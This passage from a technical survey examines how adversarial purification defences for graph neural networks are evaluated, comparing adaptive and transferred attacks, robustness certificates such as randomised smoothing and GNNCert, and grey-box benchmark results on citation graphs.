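Image researchers have more experience with attacks on purifiers of this kind. *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* lists several earlier purifiers that proved vulnerable to BPDA, including PixelDefend and others based on autoencoders. Diffusion purifiers at first seemed to withstand such attacks. Their developers tested them with more than transferred attacks, and some computed gradients through the whole denoising process with the adjoint method, which avoids storing every intermediate step.

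Those tests were still too weak. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim pointed out that researchers were using attacks designed for adversarially trained classifiers, which are not necessarily the strongest against a randomized purifier with many steps. When they used PGD and averaged the gradients over the purifier's randomness, they measured considerably lower robustness than earlier evaluations had.

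The result doesn't transfer directly to graphs, where edges are discrete and the diffusion models are different. But the image purifiers' robustness turned out to be overstated even though they had been tested with adaptive attacks, and the published evidence for DiffSP and GDDM is weaker than the evidence for those purifiers was.

### Filters built on language models

Some recent filters compare papers by language-model embeddings instead of shared words. One of them made poisoned models more accurate in the 2026 study of language-model-enhanced GNNs mentioned earlier. Embeddings should separate topics better than word overlap does, since two papers on different topics can share common words.

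To an attacker, though, a filter with fixed embeddings works like Jaccard-GCN. The text doesn't change when edges do, so the attacker can again work out beforehand which pairs pass. Even if the filter let through just 5% of the 3.1 million pairs in Cora ML, the attacker could choose the 253 pairs the attack needs from about 154,000.

The filter's value depends on how harmful those remaining edges are. If nearly all of them join papers on the same topic, the filter could be a real obstacle. Higher accuracy on poisoned graphs can be evidence of this only if the attacker took the filter into account when choosing the poison.

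### The tests side by side

The table covers the tests discussed in this section. For GOOD-AT, it refers to Lee and Park's comparison, not to the adaptive attacks by GOOD-AT's own developers.

| Purifier | Attacks | What the attack was optimised against | Treatment of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPR-GAE | PR-BCD and its local version (evasion) | Purifier and classifier together | Direct attacks on robust and adversarially trained GNNs; only transferred attacks on other purifiers |
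| GOOD-AT | PR-BCD (evasion) | Undefended GCN | Same transferred attack |
| ProGAP | Metattack, GraD and a heuristic attack; a separate test with Greedy-Grad-Descent | Surrogate GNN in the main tests; unspecified in the test described as adaptive | GPR-GAE missing from the test described as adaptive |
| DiffSP | Nine evasion attacks, including PR-BCD and Nettack | Classifier without the purifier, according to the stated goal | Same set of attacks |
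| GDDM | Nettack and GraD (poisoning) | Surrogate without the purifier | Same two attacks; DiffSP included |

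## What does it show when a purifier survives an adaptive attack?

A purifier can survive an adaptive attack because no perturbation within the budget does much harm, or because the attack failed to find one that does. The measured accuracy looks the same in both cases.

Without a certificate, the evidence that a purifier is robust is only as good as the evidence that the attack was strong. Calling an attack "adaptive" doesn't show that it was strong. Tramèr and colleagues found that developers of image defences often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for their own. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences in that study, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

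### Signs of a weak attack

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, collected checks on attack strength. Each comes from real evaluations with a flaw that the check would have exposed. The list includes the five warning signs described earlier and adds several more. These are the most useful for purifiers:

| Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|
| An attack on the full defence does at least as well as a transferred one | It can use everything the transferred attack uses, and more |
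| Accuracy falls as the budget grows, to near zero if the budget is unlimited | A larger budget allows every smaller perturbation too |
| Doubling the number of steps changes little | Otherwise the attack stopped too early |
| New starting points and other losses change little | Otherwise the result depends on luck or on a poor loss |
| Gradient-free search does not beat gradients | Otherwise the gradients are probably misleading |
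| The same attack badly hurts an undefended model | Otherwise the attack may simply contain a mistake |
| A random defence fails once its randomness is fixed | Otherwise something besides randomness is blocking the attack |

An evaluation can pass the first check on average but fail it on individual inputs, because a direct attack may do more damage overall yet miss some inputs that a transferred attack breaks. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks input by input and studying the cases that only the weaker attack breaks. They also advise computing the transferred attack on a model as similar as possible to the defended one. When the defence is a purifier, the obvious choice is the same classifier without it.

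Restarting an attack or running it for more steps can't reveal that its loss is poorly chosen. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even a perfect optimiser can fail if a higher loss doesn't always mean a stronger attack. The researcher therefore has to change the loss as well, for example by pushing a node towards each wrong class in turn instead of only away from the right one.

The test on an undefended model works best if the researcher turns off only the purifier, for instance by lowering its threshold until it deletes nothing. A new attack method should also succeed against defences already known to be weak, such as SVD-GCN.

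If a defence makes random choices, the researcher can first attack it with those choices fixed, then gradually restore the randomness and average the gradient over more random draws. A perturbation that works for a moderate number of draws will often work for new ones, so having a huge number of possible outcomes doesn't make a defence correspondingly hard to attack. The final test should use new draws.

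Like the five warning signs, the longer list is not conclusive. Carlini and colleagues call it "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defences to pass every check, and note that some of the strongest known defences don't.

### What changes on a graph

The unlimited-budget check needs the most adjustment for graphs. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, so accuracy should fall to zero. But an attacker who can change only a graph's edges leaves the node features intact, so the accuracy of a model that relies on those features may never get close to zero.

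A better test is to delete every edge. The model then has only the features, so its accuracy should drop to about that of an MLP or lower. If a purifier stays well above an MLP under an unlimited attack, the attack is probably broken, or the model has memorised the clean graph. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditVotes*, repeat an earlier warning that such memorisation can make a model look perfectly robust on test nodes that were in the graph during training. That is not evidence of robustness on new nodes, so they keep the test nodes out of the training graph.

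To check that accuracy falls as the budget grows, the researcher has to look at each attack's own curve, because an envelope like the one Mujkanovic and colleagues report would hide an attack that becomes weaker with a larger budget.

If a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack, this is weaker evidence of misleading gradients on graphs than on images. PGD can lose strength when its fractional edges are converted to real ones, so brute force can win even when the gradients are accurate. The gradient attack still overestimated the defence's robustness, so the researcher should report the lower accuracy. Brute force is too slow for global attacks, but there are other gradient-free methods, such as the evolutionary search in *EvA* (2025).

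Random search is a much weaker test. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Image researchers can count an image as broken if any attack breaks it, and the same is fair for attacks on single nodes. In a global attack, however, all the nodes share one altered graph, so picking the worst graph separately for each node would amount to an attack that nobody could carry out within the budget. Comparing attacks node by node can still help explain why a global attack failed, but it doesn't give a valid accuracy figure.

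### Randomised smoothing

A certificate avoids the question of attack strength, because it is a proof about every perturbation within the budget. The main method for GNNs is randomised smoothing. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, developed a version suited to graphs:

1. Make many random copies of the graph. In each one, delete every existing edge with probability $p_-$ and add every missing edge with probability $p_+$.
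2. Run the classifier on each copy and count the votes for each class.
3. Predict the class with the most votes.
4. Calculate how far any allowed perturbation could shift the vote. If the winner is certain to stay ahead, the prediction is certified.

Graphs need two probabilities because most pairs of nodes are unconnected. On a version of Cora ML with 2,810 nodes, flipping each pair with a 1% chance would give each node about 28 random neighbours, compared with about six real ones.

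The calculation in step 4 is possible because the clean and attacked graphs can produce the same random copies. Suppose the noise only deletes edges, with $p_- = 0.8$, and the classifier predicts the correct class for 90% of the clean graph's copies.

If the attacker adds $r$ edges, the noise deletes all of them in a fraction $0.8^r$ of the copies. Those copies look exactly like copies of the clean graph, so the model classifies 90% of them correctly. Even if it misclassifies all the other copies, the correct share is at least $0.9 \times 0.8^r$.

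If the attacker deletes $r$ edges instead, every copy looks like a copy of the clean graph in which the noise deleted the same edges. Such copies make up a share $0.8^r$ of all clean copies. In the worst case, they include all the wrong votes, which are 10% of the total. The wrong share after the attack is therefore at most $0.1 / 0.8^r$.

| Edges changed | Correct votes after additions | Correct votes after deletions |
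|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 72% | at least 88% |
| 2 | at least 58% | at least 84% |
| 3 | at least 46% | at least 80% |
| 7 | at least 19% | at least 52% |
| 8 | at least 15% | at least 40% |

The class is sure to win if its share of the vote stays above 50%, so this prediction is certified against two additions or seven deletions. Even a unanimous vote would be certified against only three additions, because $0.8^4$ is about 0.41, which is below 50%. To certify predictions against more changes, the defender can increase $p_-$ or let the noise add edges too, but both changes make the copies harder to classify.

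When the noise both adds and deletes edges, Bojchevski and colleagues sort the possible copies into groups according to how many of the attacker's $r$ changed pairs the noise has flipped. All copies in a group have the same ratio between their probabilities under the clean and attacked graphs. In the worst case, the correct votes fall in the groups most typical of the clean graph, where they help least after the attack. There are only $r + 1$ groups, however large the graph is, so the calculation is fast.

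The defender has to estimate the vote shares from a sample. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies and a cautious estimate that holds with 99% confidence, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

A defender may also receive a graph that already contains false edges. Removing them would restore the clean graph, so a certificate against deletions, computed on the received graph, shows that the prediction would have been the same without the attack. This helps because deletions are easier to certify than additions.

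Not every robustness proof is a certificate of this kind. Geisler and colleagues proved that the error of their Soft Medoid stays bounded as long as false neighbours have less than half the total weight in a node's neighbourhood. A bounded error can still be large enough to change the node's label.

### Putting a purifier inside the vote

The calculation depends only on the votes, so it works for any classifier, including a purifier followed by a GNN. Lai and colleagues clean each random copy before a GCN classifies it.

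Their simplest purifier, JacAug, extends Wu and colleagues' deletion rule. It deletes edges between papers with low Jaccard scores and adds edges between those with high ones. Its thresholds are set so that it deletes roughly as many edges as the noise added and restores roughly as many as the noise removed. Another version, SimAug, learns which features matter for the comparison. Both compute the similarities once and reuse them for all 10,000 copies, whereas a purifier such as GPR-GAE would have to process every copy from scratch.

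The purifier has to run after the noise is added. If it ran first, the certificate would count changes to the purified graph, and one false edge in the original graph can cause many such changes. In the earlier SVD-GCN example, a single link to the hub altered several other connections.

If the purifier is in the right place, the guarantee covers every attacker who stays within the budget, including one who knows the purifier perfectly. It applies only to the whole voting system, not to the same purifier used once in the ordinary way. It also assumes that the node features and the trained model are untouched. Changed features could directly mislead JacAug and SimAug, which rely only on features. Carlini and colleagues also point out that such a proof covers only the inputs it was computed for.

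Lai and colleagues also propose counting only the votes of copies on which the classifier is confident, and state that the guarantee holds for any such filter. A small example contradicts this. With $p_- = 0.8$, suppose the filter keeps only 1% of the clean copies, and they all vote correctly. The attacker adds one edge, which remains in 20% of the copies. The votes on the clean graph place no limit on how those copies behave, so they could all pass the filter and vote for the wrong class, outnumbering the correct votes by 25 to 1. The published condition would still certify the prediction, because it does not account for how many votes the filter discards. The results below do not use the filter and need only the standard certificate.

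### Certified results for edge changes

Lai and colleagues also tested their purifiers with GNNCert, whose guarantee is certain because it uses no random noise or sampling. A fixed rule assigns each edge to one of 20 groups based on the identifiers of the two nodes it connects. A classifier then casts one vote for each group's subgraph. Changing one edge affects at most one vote, so it reduces the winner's lead by at most two. If 18 subgraphs vote for one class and two for another, the first class still leads by at least two after seven edge changes. The purifier must clean each subgraph separately, because otherwise one edge could influence several votes.

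These are the shares of nodes in the 2,810-node version of Cora ML that each model classifies correctly and with a guarantee:

| Method | Changes covered | No changes | 5 changes | 10 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNCert | Any | 68.3% | 67.3% | 5.7% | 0% |
| GNNCert with JacAug | Any | 69.7% | 69.0% | 6.0% | 0% |
| GNNCert with SimAug | Any | 77.0% | 76.5% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Smoothing | Deletions | 78.1% | 65.1% | 54.9% | 48.8% |
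| Smoothing with JacAug | Deletions | 77.2% | 71.0% | 67.6% | 63.7% |
| Smoothing with SimAug | Deletions | 79.3% | 70.4% | 66.0% | 61.4% |
| Smoothing | Additions | 14.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Smoothing with JacAug | Additions | 73.8% | 69.0% | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Smoothing with SimAug | Additions | 75.0% | 72.7% | 71.9% | 71.2% |

GNNCert's results collapse at ten changes because that many could turn even a unanimous vote into a 10–10 tie. Using more groups lets it certify predictions against more changes, if the graph has enough edges. On a network of 2.4 million products, a related method with 100 groups had a certified accuracy of 83.0% against 30 changes.

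Smoothing without a purifier is useless against additions at this noise level. Its accuracy is 14% at every budget, as if it gave all nodes the same label regardless of the attack. Adding a purifier raises certified accuracy against 20 additions to about 70%.

That is a large gain, but the right comparison is with an MLP. An MLP ignores edges, so its ordinary accuracy is also its certified accuracy at any edge budget. Lai and colleagues report no MLP result alongside these figures. An MLP scored 65.0% in the global tests on Cora ML described earlier, but those tests used a smaller version of the graph and different training nodes.

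The purified graphs seem to depend heavily on the features. In the original graph, 84.8% of edges join nodes of the same class. The noise lowers this to 17.2%, and SimAug raises it to 92.4%. SimAug therefore builds a graph in which neighbours are more alike, rather than only recovering the original. On PubMed, its certified accuracy is 80.0% at every budget from 0 to 20 additions, and a model that ignored the edges would also have constant accuracy.

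### Guarantees against poisoning

The certificates above assume a model trained on clean data. For attackers who can alter the training graph, *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) applies the idea of separate votes to training. Its method, PGNNCert, divides the training graph into subgraphs, sorts them into groups with a fixed rule, and trains a separate classifier on each group, so poisoned data can corrupt only a limited number of votes. The method gives a deterministic guarantee against changes to edges, nodes and features.

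However, dividing a graph leaves very few edges in each part. Spreading the 5,069 edges of the smaller Cora ML graph over 20 groups would leave about 253 in each, or an average of one neighbour for every five nodes. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) identifies this sparsity as the main obstacle and finds that dividing the edges gives vacuous guarantees against structure poisoning. Its method, ST-GPA, adds self-training, which uses a model's predictions as extra training labels. The paper describes ST-GPA as the first effective certificate against both structure and label poisoning for node classification.

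### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

For smoothed models, the gap can be small. Lai and colleagues attacked 30 chosen nodes in Cora ML with a gradient-based attack that made up to five changes per node. An undefended GCN's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 40.0%. With JacAug smoothing, accuracy stayed at 93.3%, and with SimAug smoothing it fell from 96.7% to 93.3%, a difference of one node.

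These levels can't be compared with the certified figures, which cover all test nodes and use stronger noise, but the losses in accuracy can be compared roughly. Five additions lower certified accuracy by 4.8 points with JacAug and by 2.3 points with SimAug. The attack may have been weak, but the certificate shows that no choice of five additions could do much more damage to the certified model.

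Against local attacks, the accuracy a defence guarantees can even be higher than the accuracy other defences achieve in practice. GNNCert with SimAug has a certified accuracy of 74.2% against any seven changes, while RUNG reached 69.3% in the local tests described earlier, with a budget of about eight changes on average. The studies used different versions of the graph and different nodes, so the comparison is rough. The MLP, which ignores the graph, reached 72.6% in those local tests, so GNNCert's advantage over it may be small.

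The purifiers in earlier sections have no comparable certificate when used without voting. Their accuracy under attack is an upper bound on their worst-case accuracy, and no lower bound has been proved.

Even for smoothed models, the certificates do not cover global attacks. A 5% budget on this version of Cora ML allows 399 changes, while the certificates in Lai and colleagues' comparison cover at most 48. Some of the gap would remain even with perfect methods, because these certificates consider each node's worst perturbation separately. Suppose 20 well-chosen changes could flip the prediction for any single node. Certified accuracy at 20 changes would then be zero, but a global attacker with 20 changes might flip only a handful of predictions, since each node requires changes to a different set of edges.

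## Is an attacker who knows everything too strong a test?

An adaptive test often overstates the threat a purifier will face in use, because few real attackers know the defence in detail. It is still the right way to find out how much a purifier can withstand.

A fraudster who fakes links to get past a bank's credit-scoring model rarely knows which model the bank uses, let alone the model's parameters or the labels of other customers. The fraudster also controls only a few accounts, whereas the attacks in earlier sections can connect any two nodes. If a bank rejects a purifier because it fails against an attack that nobody can carry out, the bank loses protection against the attackers it does face.

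Mujkanovic and colleagues concede that transferred attacks matter for security, since a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data. Ngo and colleagues call white-box access a strong and often unrealistic assumption, and built a large benchmark around a grey-box attacker instead.

### A benchmark with grey-box attackers

The benchmark consists of more than 453,000 experiments, each a single training run. It covers seven attacks, four undefended models, nine defences and six graphs. Four of the graphs are citation networks, and the other two are networks of Wikipedia pages in which neighbours often belong to different classes. Every attack targets one node at a time and makes one to five changes.

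Each attack that needs a surrogate uses the same one throughout, usually a GCN. Ngo and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks built to defeat a particular defence, because in their setting neither side knows the other's method.

These are the shares of targets that each model misclassified on Cora under evasion. Each model had classified all its targets correctly before the attack.

| Attack | Changes | GCN | Jaccard-GCN | GNNGuard | RUNG | GRAND |
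|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude baseline | 1 | 13.2% | 12.0% | 6.3% | 22.8% | 34.1% |
| Nettack | 1 | 29.6% | 23.5% | 6.8% | 19.2% | 12.7% |
| PR-BCD from a surrogate | 1 | 32.1% | 20.9% | 8.1% | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Crude baseline | 5 | 32.1% | 30.8% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 72.0% |
| Nettack | 5 | 63.7% | 55.9% | 25.1% | 42.7% | 51.7% |

GNNGuard is the best evidence for the objection. With one change computed on a surrogate, PR-BCD fools the GCN on 32.1% of targets and GNNGuard on only 8.1%. The crude baseline does almost as well against GNNGuard, so the surrogate barely helped the attacker. A bank that expected only such attackers would gain a lot from GNNGuard, even though the defence did worse than an undefended GCN in the global adaptive tests of 2022. The ranking of defences also depends on the attacker, since GNNGuard is well ahead of RUNG here but was well behind it in the adaptive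 tests by Hou and colleagues.

By contrast, GRAND looks much safer than the GCN after one change when judged by PR-BCD and Nettack, yet the crude baseline fools GRAND on 34.1% of targets and the GCN on only 13.2%. After two changes, it fools GRAND on 63.5%. This baseline chooses at random whether to add or delete an edge. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the one with the most neighbours. It uses no model or labels, so an attacker who knows nothing about GRAND could use it. A transferred attack can therefore underestimate even what an uninformed attacker can do.

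A weakness of the benchmark's measure is that any model that ignores the graph scores a perfect 0%, however inaccurate it is, because only the nodes it classifies correctly count as targets. On one of the Wikipedia networks, GNNGuard got this score against every attack because it had deleted all the edges.

### The choice of targets and settings

Many researchers choose targets as Zügner and colleagues did for Nettack, taking ten nodes that the model classifies with the largest margin, ten that it only just gets right, and 20 at random. Ngo and colleagues kept the first two groups, reduced the random group to ten, and added the ten correctly classified nodes with the most neighbours and the ten with the fewest.

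This lowered the success of attacks on undefended models by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by about 15 points on PubMed. For a GCN on PubMed under PR-BCD with two changes, the share of misclassified targets fell from about 63% to 37%. The difference is due to well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack. Under three strong attacks on Cora, undefended models misclassified 88% of targets with one neighbour, 61% of those with five and 31% of those with ten.

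Ngo and colleagues conclude that evaluations which ignore degree overstate both the power of attacks and the fragility of GNNs. That follows if the attacker is allowed the same number of changes for every node, but five changes alter a node with one neighbour far more than a node with 50. The 2022 study found that the number of changes needed is roughly proportional to degree, so setting the budget as a share of degree would probably remove much of the effect of degree on the results.

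Neither set of targets is a random sample of the graph. A fifth of the nodes in the newer set are among the best connected, and another fifth are barely classified correctly before the attack. The 32.1% figure applies to this mixture, so it doesn't estimate the share of all Cora papers that one edge can flip.

The settings of the attacked model matter too. Many studies attack a model with fixed settings. Ngo and colleagues instead chose the settings with the best validation accuracy on clean data, as a developer would. Tuning the settings this way changed the share of misclassified targets by 5.2 points on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. The largest shifts came with SGA, an attack that searches only a small subgraph around the target. When SGA poisoned the graph for GIN, another undefended GNN, tuning made the model about 15 points more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer. On PubMed,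 tuning sometimes made models more robust.

Shifts of this size are as large as many reported differences between defences, so a comparison is fair only if every model is tuned by the same rule. The 2022 study did this too, but it tuned its models to withstand adaptive attacks. Tuning for clean accuracy is probably closer to what people do in practice.

### Why adapting the attack seemed to change little

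Ngo and colleagues also ran PR-BCD directly on some defended models and found only marginal differences from the surrogate version. This seems to contradict the average fall of 40% that Mujkanovic and colleagues measured. But the adaptive version accounts for only about 1,500 of the 453,461 runs, and the comparison covers just two defences, ElasticGNN and RGCN. These are the shares of misclassified targets on Cora under evasion:

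| Changes | ElasticGNN, surrogate | ElasticGNN, adaptive | RGCN, surrogate | RGCN, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7% | 24.8% | 32.4% | 27.7% |
| 2 | 32.0% | 30.7% | 58.0% | 49.3% |
| 3 | 41.6% | 37.9% | 62.0% | 56.1% |
| 4 | 44.8% | 45.5% | 64.7% | 60.5% |
| 5 | 50.4% | 50.1% | 64.9% | 62.9% |

(One caption in the paper labels the surrogate version as the adaptive one, but its numbers match the surrogate results elsewhere in the paper.)

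Against RGCN, the adaptive attack did less damage than the surrogate attack at all five budgets, so it must have missed perturbations that the surrogate attack found. It therefore fails the first check for a weak attack described earlier, and the small differences are poor evidence of how much adaptation can achieve.

The two studies also differ in most other respects:

| | 2026 comparison | 2022 study |
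|---|---|---|
| Defences | ElasticGNN and RGCN | Seven, including five purifiers |
| Targets | Single nodes | Single nodes and whole test sets |
| Largest budget | Five changes per target | 200% of the target's degree, or 15% of all edges |
| Adaptive attack | PR-BCD run on the defence | Strongest of several attacks, adjusted for each defence |
| Hard filters | None in these two defences | Relaxed or switched off during the search |

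The budgets explain little, at least for single nodes. A typical Cora paper has about four neighbours, so one to five changes are 25% to 125% of its degree, well within the range of the 2022 tests.

The choice of defences probably matters most. Neither ElasticGNN nor RGCN deletes edges below a threshold, so an edge that harms a GCN will usually harm them too. The 2022 results fit this explanation and make a small gap for RGCN unsurprising. Under global evasion, adapting the attack lowered RGCN's robustness score by about 21%, compared with about 62% for GNNGuard.

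The benchmark tested GNNGuard, Jaccard-GCN and GARNET only with attacks that did not account for them, although these purifiers are likely to have a larger gap. Running PR-BCD unchanged on GNNGuard might not have revealed the gap either, because GNNGuard's threshold hides gradients.

### How much protection secrecy gives

A grey-box score depends partly on which attack the researcher chose, whereas the worst case within a budget depends only on the defence, the data and the budget. For example, GRAND's apparent error rate after one change more than doubles when the crude baseline replaces PR-BCD, although the defence is the same. A grey-box result can therefore go out of date as soon as attackers change their methods.

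Relying on an attacker's ignorance is also risky because secrets get out. Developers of purifiers usually publish the method and often the code. Cryptographers design ciphers to stay secure even if everything except the key is public, since replacing a key is much easier than replacing a cipher. Most purifiers have no equivalent of a key, so a bank whose purifier becomes known to fraudsters may need a different defence.

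An attacker also doesn't need to know everything to break a purifier. Jaccard-GCN's rule has no learned parameters, so a grey-box attacker, who already has the node features, can work out which edges will survive from the method's name and a guess at the threshold. For SVD-GCN, the same attacker needs only the method's name and the number of patterns the method keeps. If a purifier has learned parameters, an attacker who knows the method can train a copy on the same data.

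The 2022 poisoning results show that an adaptive attack can work without the model's final parameters, which don't exist yet when the attacker changes the graph. In the global poisoning tests on Cora ML, adapting the attack lowered the seven defences' scores by about 44% on average, much the same as under evasion.

An attacker may not need to know which purifier is in use, since the poisoned graphs built for Pro-GNN did serious damage to the other models too. An attacker who is unsure of the defence can also choose false neighbours that somewhat resemble the target, which makes them more likely to get past a similarity filter.

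Secrecy still offers some protection. The perturbations built for SVD-GCN were almost useless against other defences, so an attacker who guesses the wrong defence can use the whole perturbation budget to little effect. Transferred attacks measure this protection, and their results still support the limited claim that a purifier stops perturbations made without knowledge of it.

### When a wrong answer isn't a failure

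Another objection is that most attacks on many nodes at once limit only the total number of changes, as Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*. By their count, a 5% budget on the larger version of Cora ML allows 798 changes, while the average paper in the dataset has only 5.68 neighbours.

The graph has 7,981 edges, so the figure of 798 apparently counts each edge in both directions and represents 399 changes. That is still enough to replace all the neighbours of about 35 papers with an average number of neighbours, or of nearly 200 papers with only one. Gosch and colleagues call such perturbations degenerate.

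If an attacker replaces a node's whole neighbourhood, the original label may no longer be the right answer. For example, suppose that two topics, neural networks and theory, are equally common, and that 80% of a paper's links lead to papers on its own topic. Each link to a neural-network paper then makes that topic four times as likely, and each link to a theory paper makes it four times less likely. Suppose also that a paper's words favour neural networks by 3 to 1. An attacker replaces one neural-network neighbour with a theory paper:

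| Paper | Odds of neural networks before | Odds after |
|---|---|---|
| One neighbour, on neural networks | 12 to 1 | 3 to 4 |
| Ten neighbours, eight on neural networks | 12,288 to 1 | 768 to 1 |

The same two changes, a deletion and an addition, reverse the evidence about the first paper's class but hardly matter for the second, so an ideal classifier would now classify the first paper as theory.

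Whether that is a mistake depends on what the new link represents. In a social network, a person who really changes friends may join a different group, and the new label would be correct. A forged citation doesn't change what a paper is about, so the new label would be wrong, but the purifier isn't at fault because no classifier that sees only this graph could detect the error.

The objection is strongest for local attacks with a budget of one or two times the target's degree, because the attacker can outnumber or replace the real neighbours. It also applies to the 2026 benchmark, where an attacker could make five changes to a node with one neighbour. Part of the 88% error rate for such nodes may come from changes that no defence could have corrected.

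However, it can't explain the worst global results. In 2022, 253 changes lowered SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora ML to 9%, so it misclassified more than 1,800 of the 1,988 test papers. Those changes have 506 endpoints, so at least 1,300 of the misclassified papers had no links added or removed. Even if SVD-GCN had misclassified a quarter of the test papers before the attack, around 800 of these errors would be new.

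### Limiting the changes around each node

Gosch and colleagues developed an attack with a more realistic budget, locally constrained randomised block coordinate descent (LR-BCD). It limits the changes in the whole graph and around each node $i$:

$$\sum_{i<j} |A'_{ij} - A_{ij}| \le \Delta, \qquad \sum_{j} |A'_{ij} - A_{ij}| \le \Delta_i \;\text{ for every } i .$$

Gosch and colleagues describe LR-BCD as the first attack on many nodes together to combine local limits with a global limit. Attacks on a single node already had local limits. For example, if the local limit $\Delta_i$ is half of a node's degree, a paper with ten neighbours can undergo five changes and a paper with two neighbours only one. Every added or deleted edge counts towards the limits of both its nodes.

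These limits may help explain GPR-GAE's puzzling result under the local version of PR-BCD, where a budget five times as large hardly lowered accuracy. Once the most vulnerable nodes reach their limits, an attacker can't use any more of the total budget on them. The small drop in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of a faulty attack than it would be without local limits.

The same paper uses attacks to train a defence. Adversarial training looks for parameters that work well on the worst graph the attacker can produce:

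$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(A', X)_i,\, y_i\big).$$

In each round, the defender attacks the current model and then trains it on the altered graph. The attack adapts as the model changes, so the defence doesn't depend on a filter fitted to perturbations of another model.

The attacker's limits during training affect what the model learns. If the training attack can replace entire neighbourhoods, a model may do best by ignoring the graph, as an MLP does. Local limits keep most of a node's neighbours genuine, so the model can gain from learning how to use them. Gosch and colleagues use GPRGNN because it can adjust how it weights neighbours much more freely than a GCN can.

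They also found that earlier tests of adversarial training allowed the kind of memorisation described in the previous section. The model had already seen the clean graph, including the test nodes, before the evasion attack. A defender could then store the clean graph and use it in place of whatever graph arrives later:

$$\tilde f(A', X) = f(A, X) \quad \text{for every } A' .$$

This model ignores every change to the graph, but it can't classify a new node. An adversarially trained GPRGNN behaved similarly. It was trained partly on labels that another model had predicted for the test nodes from the clean graph, and it memorised which features went with which label. Its accuracy stayed almost constant even under severe attacks.

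Many evasion tests are less realistic, whatever the attacker knows, because the training graph already contains the test nodes. Robustness to evasion matters mainly when the graph can also change for legitimate reasons, since otherwise the defender could keep using the clean copy from training. Gosch and colleagues therefore kept validation and test nodes out of the training graph. On Cora ML, models trained adversarially still lost only about a quarter as much accuracy under attack as models trained the ordinary way.

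As the 2022 study did, Ngo and colleagues omit adversarial training because it needs a clean graph, which a defender typically doesn't have after a poisoning attack.

### Matching the test to the claim

Much of the disagreement about realism disappears once a developer states what a purifier is supposed to do:

| Claim about the purifier | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| It stops attackers who don't know about it | Transferred attacks from several surrogates, perturbations built for other defences, and a crude baseline |
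| It still works if the method becomes public but the trained parameters stay secret | An adaptive attack on a copy that the attacker trains, checked on separately trained copies |
| It withstands every attacker within a budget | The strongest white-box adaptive attack available, plus a certificate if one exists |
| It preserves correct answers when most of a node's neighbourhood is still genuine | An adaptive attack with limits for each node, on test nodes absent from training |

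A developer who calls a purifier robust without describing the attacker is making the third claim and needs the third test. For a bank that wants to stop ordinary fraud, the first test may be enough at first, but the second shows what would happen if the fraudsters found out about the purifier. The fourth test can be combined with any of the others, because it concerns which changes the attacker may make rather than what the attacker knows.

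### The cost on large graphs

On large graphs, even the weaker tests are hard to complete. Ngo and colleagues allowed up to 120 hours for each job. On the citation network of about 169,000 papers, they could complete only three of the seven attacks, and only against two undefended models. RUNG exceeded the limit even on PubMed, where training it once took more than an hour on average, compared with about four seconds for GNNGuard.

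Some of the attacks are just as demanding. On the larger network, Nettack took about 21 minutes to find one change for one target, or more than 17 hours for 50 targets. FGA and PGD ran out of memory. PR-BCD took about 13 seconds per target and SGA about half a second, not counting the time to train the surrogate.

SGA was also the strongest of the three attacks that finished. These are the shares of misclassified targets after five changes under evasion, where GraphSAGE is another undefended GNN:

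| Attack | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Crude baseline | 36.7% | 34.7% |
| PR-BCD from a surrogate | 39.3% | 28.0% |
| SGA | 58.7% | 71.3% |

PR-BCD is the usual attack for graphs of this size, but here it was only slightly stronger than the crude baseline on one model and weaker on the other. Robustness figures for large graphs that come from PR-BCD alone, such as RUNG's, may therefore be too high. The comparison with RUNG is indirect because its developers attacked the whole test set at once and ran PR-BCD on the defence itself.

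SGA's approach could make adaptive tests of some purifiers practical. Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard score an edge using its two endpoints and, in GNNGuard's later layers, the nodes near them. An attacker could therefore run either purifier on only the part of the graph around the target, then check the result on the full graph. This shortcut doesn't work for SVD-GCN and Pro-GNN, which need the whole graph at once.
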